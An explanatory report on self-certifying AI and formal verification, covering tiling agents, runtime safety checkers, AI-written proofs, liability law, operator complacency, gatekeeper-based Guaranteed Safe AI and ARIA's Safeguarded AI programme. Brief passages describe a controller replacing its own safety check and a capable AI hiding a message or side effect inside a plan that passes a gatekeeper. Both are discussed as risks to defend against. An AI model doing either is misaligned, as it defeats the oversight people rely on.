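The theorems matter more when a system has to approve a new version of itself. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving program called the *Gödel machine*. It contains a formal description of its goal, its hardware, its own code and what is known about its environment. While it works, it also searches for proofs, and it may rewrite any part of itself, including the search, once it has proved that making the change now will achieve more than continuing to search.

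Each proof concerns one particular rewrite, so the Gödel machine doesn't have to prove its own consistency first. Schmidhuber accepted that it would have to pass up real improvements that it couldn't prove. In practice, the main difficulty is producing the proofs, because they require a precise account of how new code will perform in the world. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding program from 2025, tests each new version on programming tasks instead of using proofs. Its score on one benchmark rose from 20 to 50 per cent, which is good evidence of improvement but doesn't guarantee that the next version will be better.

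Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 why a general proof is so hard to get. They studied what they call *tiling agents*, which approve successors similar to themselves. Suppose controller A takes an action only when F proves it safe. A must decide whether to hand over control to controller B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same F. B will meet situations that A has never considered, so A can't check B's actions one by one in advance. A has to show that B acts only when F proves an action safe, and that any action F proves safe is actually safe.

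The last part of this argument is □P → P, where P can be any statement that an action is safe. By Löb's theorem, F can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. A therefore can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

B could use a weaker formal system that F can prove reliable. But B's successor would need an even weaker system, and the strength would eventually run out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this decline, but considered them only a partial solution and left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities.

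Engineers can often avoid the problem by defining safety without mentioning proofs. The tank's runtime check permits an inflow if the sensor reading + 0.1 + 3 × inflow is at most 10. To approve a new controller, engineers only have to show that its requests still go through this check. Ordinary arithmetic shows that any request the check permits is safe, however the new controller arrived at it. The problem can return if the new controller is also allowed to replace the check, which is a good reason to let only people outside the system change the check.

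### Proofs written by AI systems

Formal proofs used to take experts so long to write that they were impractical for most projects. AI systems are well suited to writing them because a proof checker rejects every faulty step, so a system can try thousands of proofs and keep one that passes.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean, after people had translated the problems by hand. In 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle produced Lean proofs for five of that year's six. By January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had found an argument for problem 728 on a list of research questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle had turned it into a Lean proof. In early 2026, a system called Gauss completed a Lean proof, begun by a human team, that establishes the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions.

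Proofs about software are closer to what a safety certificate needs. In September 2025, researchers published a test in which language models had to write programs from formal specifications, with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but only 27 per cent in Lean. Newer models probably do better.

Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement is the one people meant. The original wording of problem 728 allowed trivial answers, so mathematicians had to work out what Erdős and his co-authors had intended. Lean would also have accepted a proof of the trivial version. CERN's industrial specification had the same kind of error because it was missing a "not".

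A wrong statement can be hard to spot if its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose the tank's model assumes in one place that the level is at most 8.7 metres and in another that it is at least 9 metres. No level satisfies both assumptions, so every conclusion follows from them, including that the tank can't overflow at any inflow. An automatic prover that tries thousands of possible proofs may well find such a contradiction, because it gives the shortest proof. Engineers can guard against this by asking for one realistic situation that satisfies all the assumptions. They should also list the axioms behind each proof, since a Lean file can declare its own axioms.

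A proof can be correct but establish a different statement from the one the decision depends on. Such a proof may be useful elsewhere, but it is not evidence for the decision, and it does harm if an operator removes a safeguard because of it.

### Questions to ask about one certificate

Suppose the tank's controller requests an inflow of 0.4 metres a minute at a sensor reading of 8.6 metres, and attaches the runtime check's calculation as a certificate: the level can reach at most 8.6 + 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 = 9.9 metres. An assessor could ask the following questions:

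| Question | For the tank |
|---|---|
| What exactly does the certificate prove? | The level stays below 10 metres if the valve starts closing after a minute. It doesn't prove that the tank never runs dry. |
| Does it cover the action that will happen? | Only if the checker reads 0.4 from the command sent to the valve, not from the certificate. |
| Who supplies the measurements? | The sensor should send 8.6 directly to the checker. The controller must not be able to change it. |
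| What does the proof assume? | The sensor is accurate to 0.1 metres, the valve closes in two minutes, and no other water enters. |
| Can all the assumptions be true at once? | Yes, for example with a true level of 8.6 metres and a valve in good order. |
| Who has checked the checker? | It only adds and compares numbers, so an engineer can prove it correct. Someone other than the controller's developer should do so. |
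| How long is the certificate valid? | One minute. After that, the controller needs a new one or the valve closes. |
| What happens if the certificate is missing, late or wrong? | The valve closes, as the previous certificate showed to be safe. |

It also helps to know how wrong each assumption can be before the conclusion fails. The certificate leaves a margin of 0.1 metres. If the other assumptions hold, the sensor's error could be 0.2 metres instead of 0.1, or the valve could take 15 seconds longer to close, and the tank would still not overflow. But it could overflow if both happened, because each uses the whole margin.

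If the valve takes two and a half minutes to close, the water can reach 8.7 + 3.5 × 0.4 = 10.1 metres, and the checker will still accept the certificate. Timing the valve with a stopwatch is therefore a better use of the assessor's time than rechecking the arithmetic.

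## What follows if systems can certify their own decisions

When DFKI announced its walking-robot project, Kückens called the implications of an AI system that can mathematically verify its decisions "far-reaching", but did not say what they were. Researchers have measured one economic effect, in a laboratory where a robot worked beside people. The effects on approval, market access and legal responsibility are still predictions.

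### Approving one checker instead of many controllers

If a safety argument depends on a controller's weights, a manufacturer that retrains it every month has to satisfy an assessor every month. If a separate checker tests every action, the assessor could examine the checker once and largely ignore the controller. Pek and Althoff expect this benefit from their check on self-driving cars. They write that such methods "require less effort for certification" and that authorities could certify the formal model behind theirs. No road authority is known to have approved a car on this basis.

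How much approval work the checker saves depends on which part of the system changes. Suppose a car maker releases twelve updates in a year, eight to the program that plans the car's path and four to the network that detects other road users. The checker makes the eight planning updates much easier to approve, because an unsafe plan fails the check. The checker doesn't help with the four detection updates, because it gets its list of road users from that network. A heavier battery would also reopen the safety case, because it changes the braking distance that the check relies on.

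The assessor can't ignore the planner completely. A new version that triggers the fallback ten times as often may be safe in the model and still cause rear-end collisions on the road.

An authority also needs to know that a proof describes the actual machine being assessed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem. She also expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Assessors would then spend less time on the controller and more on the hardest questions.

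Cheaper approval would probably lead many manufacturers to buy the same approved checker. This would help small firms that can't afford to develop their own, but it would also concentrate the risk. Suppose each checker has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault. If ten manufacturers use ten independently developed checkers, the chance that all ten products have a faulty checker is 1 in 10²⁰, compared with 1 in 100 if they share one. More people would examine a shared checker, which should make a fault less likely, but any fault that remained would affect every product at once.

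### Which functions could open to learned control

Engineers can use a checker to let a learned system control a function only if they can express the danger in quantities that the checker can measure reliably. They also need limits on how the machine behaves and a safe fallback. Chemical valves, power station schedules and robot arms are good candidates because their dangers can be expressed as pressure, power flow and distance, respectively.

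European machinery law could encourage this design, because its rules are stricter for a program that stops a robot arm when people come near than for software that plans the arm's path. A manufacturer could combine a path planner that learns with a hand-written stopping program. This would probably avoid the compulsory outside assessment for self-evolving safety components, as long as the stopping program relies on a conventional sensor, such as a laser scanner, instead of a learned camera system.

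Dosing systems would benefit only partly. A certificate can show that a drug stays below a harmful concentration in a modelled patient, but the manufacturer would still need clinical evidence that the treatment works.

Other functions would gain little, because nobody can state the required property. Engineers can't define which images contain a pedestrian, doctors disagree about the right blood pressure target in sepsis, and "good seamanship" has no agreed formula. Such functions can still reach the market based on test results, as driverless taxis have.

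### What self-verification saved beside a robot

*Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification*, by Althoff, Giusti and colleagues, reports the measured economic effect. Their robot arms consist of standard modules that store their own dimensions and weights, so an assembled arm can build a model of itself. Before each short movement, a program confirms that the arm can stop before anyone could touch it, using the same kind of check as in the Munich test cars.

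Thirty people fetched jigsaw pieces from the robot's workspace and put the puzzle together on another table. Some worked beside the self-verifying robot. For the others, the robot stopped whenever a person entered its workspace, a method that existing safety standards provide for. Each person did the task twelve times within eight days. The self-verifying robot spent 36 per cent less time idle, and both groups took about the same time to finish.

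The value of this saving depends on how much the robot stood idle before. If people interrupt a robot for a quarter of its shift, cutting that idle time by 36 per cent raises its working time from 75 to 84 per cent of the shift, a gain of 12 per cent. If they interrupt it for only 4 per cent of the shift, the gain is about 1.5 per cent. The robot in the study repeated set movements and produced nothing, so a factory would have to measure its own gain in output.

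The larger saving may come from rebuilding a robot for a new job without a new safety analysis. Althoff and colleagues argue that other methods require a separate analysis for each application, which is expensive for a factory that makes small batches. However, they didn't rebuild the robot during the user study or measure the cost of approval.

### Who is liable when a certified decision causes harm

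The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

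A valid certificate is therefore not a defence in itself. Suppose a certified robot arm hits a worker:

| What was wrong | Example | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The proof | A bug makes the checker accept an unsafe movement | The checker is defective. Its supplier and the robot's manufacturer can both be liable. |
| The sensor | A scanner places the worker half a metre too far away | If the scanner is defective, its maker and the robot's manufacturer can both be liable. If the error is within the scanner's published limits, the defect is probably in the robot's design. |
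| The model | The certificate assumes that hands move at up to 2 metres a second, and the worker's hand moved at 3 | The calculation is correct, but the robot may still be defective, because a manufacturer can foresee that people sometimes move that fast. |

A wrong model will probably cause the most disputes. The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use if the defect came from an assumption that the manufacturer wrote into the certificate. The list of assumptions that helps an assessor before an accident also helps an injured person's lawyer make a claim.

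National law decides whether the employer is also at fault, for instance for moving the scanner. But the employer's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the worker if a defect also contributed. The manufacturer also can't easily blame what a machine learned after the sale, because courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and the manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from software or updates under its control.

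Pek and Althoff see another legal use for proofs: after a collision, the operator of a verified car could use them to show that another road user broke the traffic rules. This works only if the car detected everyone. If the network missed a cyclist, the stored proof is valid only for a road without her and provides no evidence that she did anything wrong. A court would need the raw sensor recordings as well as the certificate. Under the directive, the court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply.

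### Whether people check less

Someone who supervises a certified system can reasonably stop checking what the proof covers, but she may also stop checking the sensors and assumptions, which it does not cover. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors a year, 60 in planning and 40 in sensing, and its operators catch 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. If a checker then eliminates the planning errors, but the operators relax and catch only half of the sensing errors, 20 still get through and the system is no safer.

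Experiments with other automated aids suggest that operators do relax. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer that warned them of important events. They told the students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the ordinary gauges were always right. When the computer failed to give a warning, students who relied on it missed 41 per cent of the events, while those without a computer missed 3 per cent of them.

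Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

Training can help people check automated advice. In a simulated process plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared people who had seen a diagnostic aid make mistakes during training with people who had only heard that it might. The first group checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A plant could similarly hold drills in which a certificate is valid but a sensor is wrong.

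None of these aids gave a mathematical proof, and no experiment seems to have compared certified advice with the same advice uncertified. The word "proved" might make people even less watchful, or a clear list of assumptions might help them watch for the right things.

The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. The Act makes no exception for systems that certify their own decisions. These duties begin to apply to medical devices in August 2028. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, too many for a patient to review one by one. She could still check an assumption that the pump can't, such as whether she has eaten since her last entry, so a prompt to confirm this would be more useful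 than a green tick showing that the dose was certified.

### Extending the idea to general AI systems

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that can write, plan and use software in many fields. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose an approach with three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
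- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* provides a proof, which others can audit, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

In one version, the AI system can't act directly. It submits a plan, with a proof that the plan meets the specification, to a "gatekeeper", which checks the proof and carries out the plan only if the proof is valid. For a power grid, the specification might limit the probability of an overload to one in a million. Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme, cites such probabilities in reply to critics who say the approach promises a failure rate of zero.

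A capable AI system might hide a message or an unwanted side effect in a plan that passes every check. If a million different schedules meet the specification, the choice among them can carry about 20 bits of hidden information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. For example, the specification could ask for the cheapest schedule and include a fixed rule for breaking ties. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

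Ammann doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, because safe conversation is too hard to specify. She considers it better suited to power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, her defence of the approach, finds the case inconsistent because advocates use narrow, well-understood fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary.

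In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) unless its developer can give quantitative safety bounds, as the law already requires for medicines. But the bounds for medicines come from clinical trials rather than proofs, so the comparison supports requiring numbers more than it supports requiring mathematical certainty.

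### Dickson's objection and the replies

Dickson makes the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, where he argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in a landing computer, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

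Dickson considers the threats that worry AI researchers most to be much harder to model. One proposal is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make anything harmful. Predicting the harm from a new virus, he says, would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was at the limit of what researchers could do, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

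Ammann replies that a model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can support a proof without predicting the temperature. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

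Her reply shows that nobody has to simulate a whole body, but the test may still reject almost everything. Suppose a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 surface proteins, which makes 30,000 pairs to check. If the test wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, it will flag about three pairs per harmless virus, and about 95 per cent of these viruses will fail. To fail fewer than 1 per cent of them, the test could wrongly flag only about one pair in three million, while never missing a dangerous one. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that modelling biology this well would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

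Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defends a much simpler property. A board of biosafety experts would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would have to prove only that it makes nothing else. Engineers can state this property exactly, and it doesn't require a model of the human body. The experts would still decide which sequences are safe, and the synthesiser couldn't make a new one until they approved it. This could be acceptable for a laboratory that mostly orders known sequences.

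Omohundro also argues in reply to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This is a good answer for a lock or a computer chip, but it is less convincing when the harm occurs in something the engineers didn't design. Another commenter describes a program whose ordinary requests to a database elsewhere on the internet happen to trigger an unknown bug there. The program's developers can prove what it does, but they would need a model of every system it might contact to rule out that harm.

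The two sides also disagree about how much AI can help. Dickson accepts that AI systems will get better at finding proofs, but doubts that they will produce adequate models of the physical world before they become dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for cases missing from the specification, while people check the results. Progress on mathematical proofs supports only part of her case, because a proof checker cannot detect that a model has left something out.

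### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

The critic who objected to Ammann's case also called the approach "vaporware", a product advertised but never delivered, and asked for a demonstration. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had set out to provide one through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. In *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the University of Oxford reported that nine teams would develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical uses. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

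The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, it cancelled plans to develop specialised AI systems to write the necessary models and proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of these abilities soon anyway. The £18 million set aside for the cancelled work went to software tools for modelling and proof.

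ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the nine teams can finish their current work. The original plan was to show that access through a gatekeeper is much safer than open access to a general-purpose model. The plan assumed that developers would keep high-risk AI off the open market, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that events have disproved this. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

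The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices.

Software is a more promising subject for proof because its code exactly describes much of what it does. An earlier US defence programme, HACMS, used formally verified components in real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by security testers. The new projects could show whether AI makes formal verification cheap enough for ordinary products.

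ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any difficulty with modelling the physical world, so the changes don't prove Dickson right. But they mean the programme will produce less evidence on his main objection. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann hasn't yet decided whether to open another call for applications before then.
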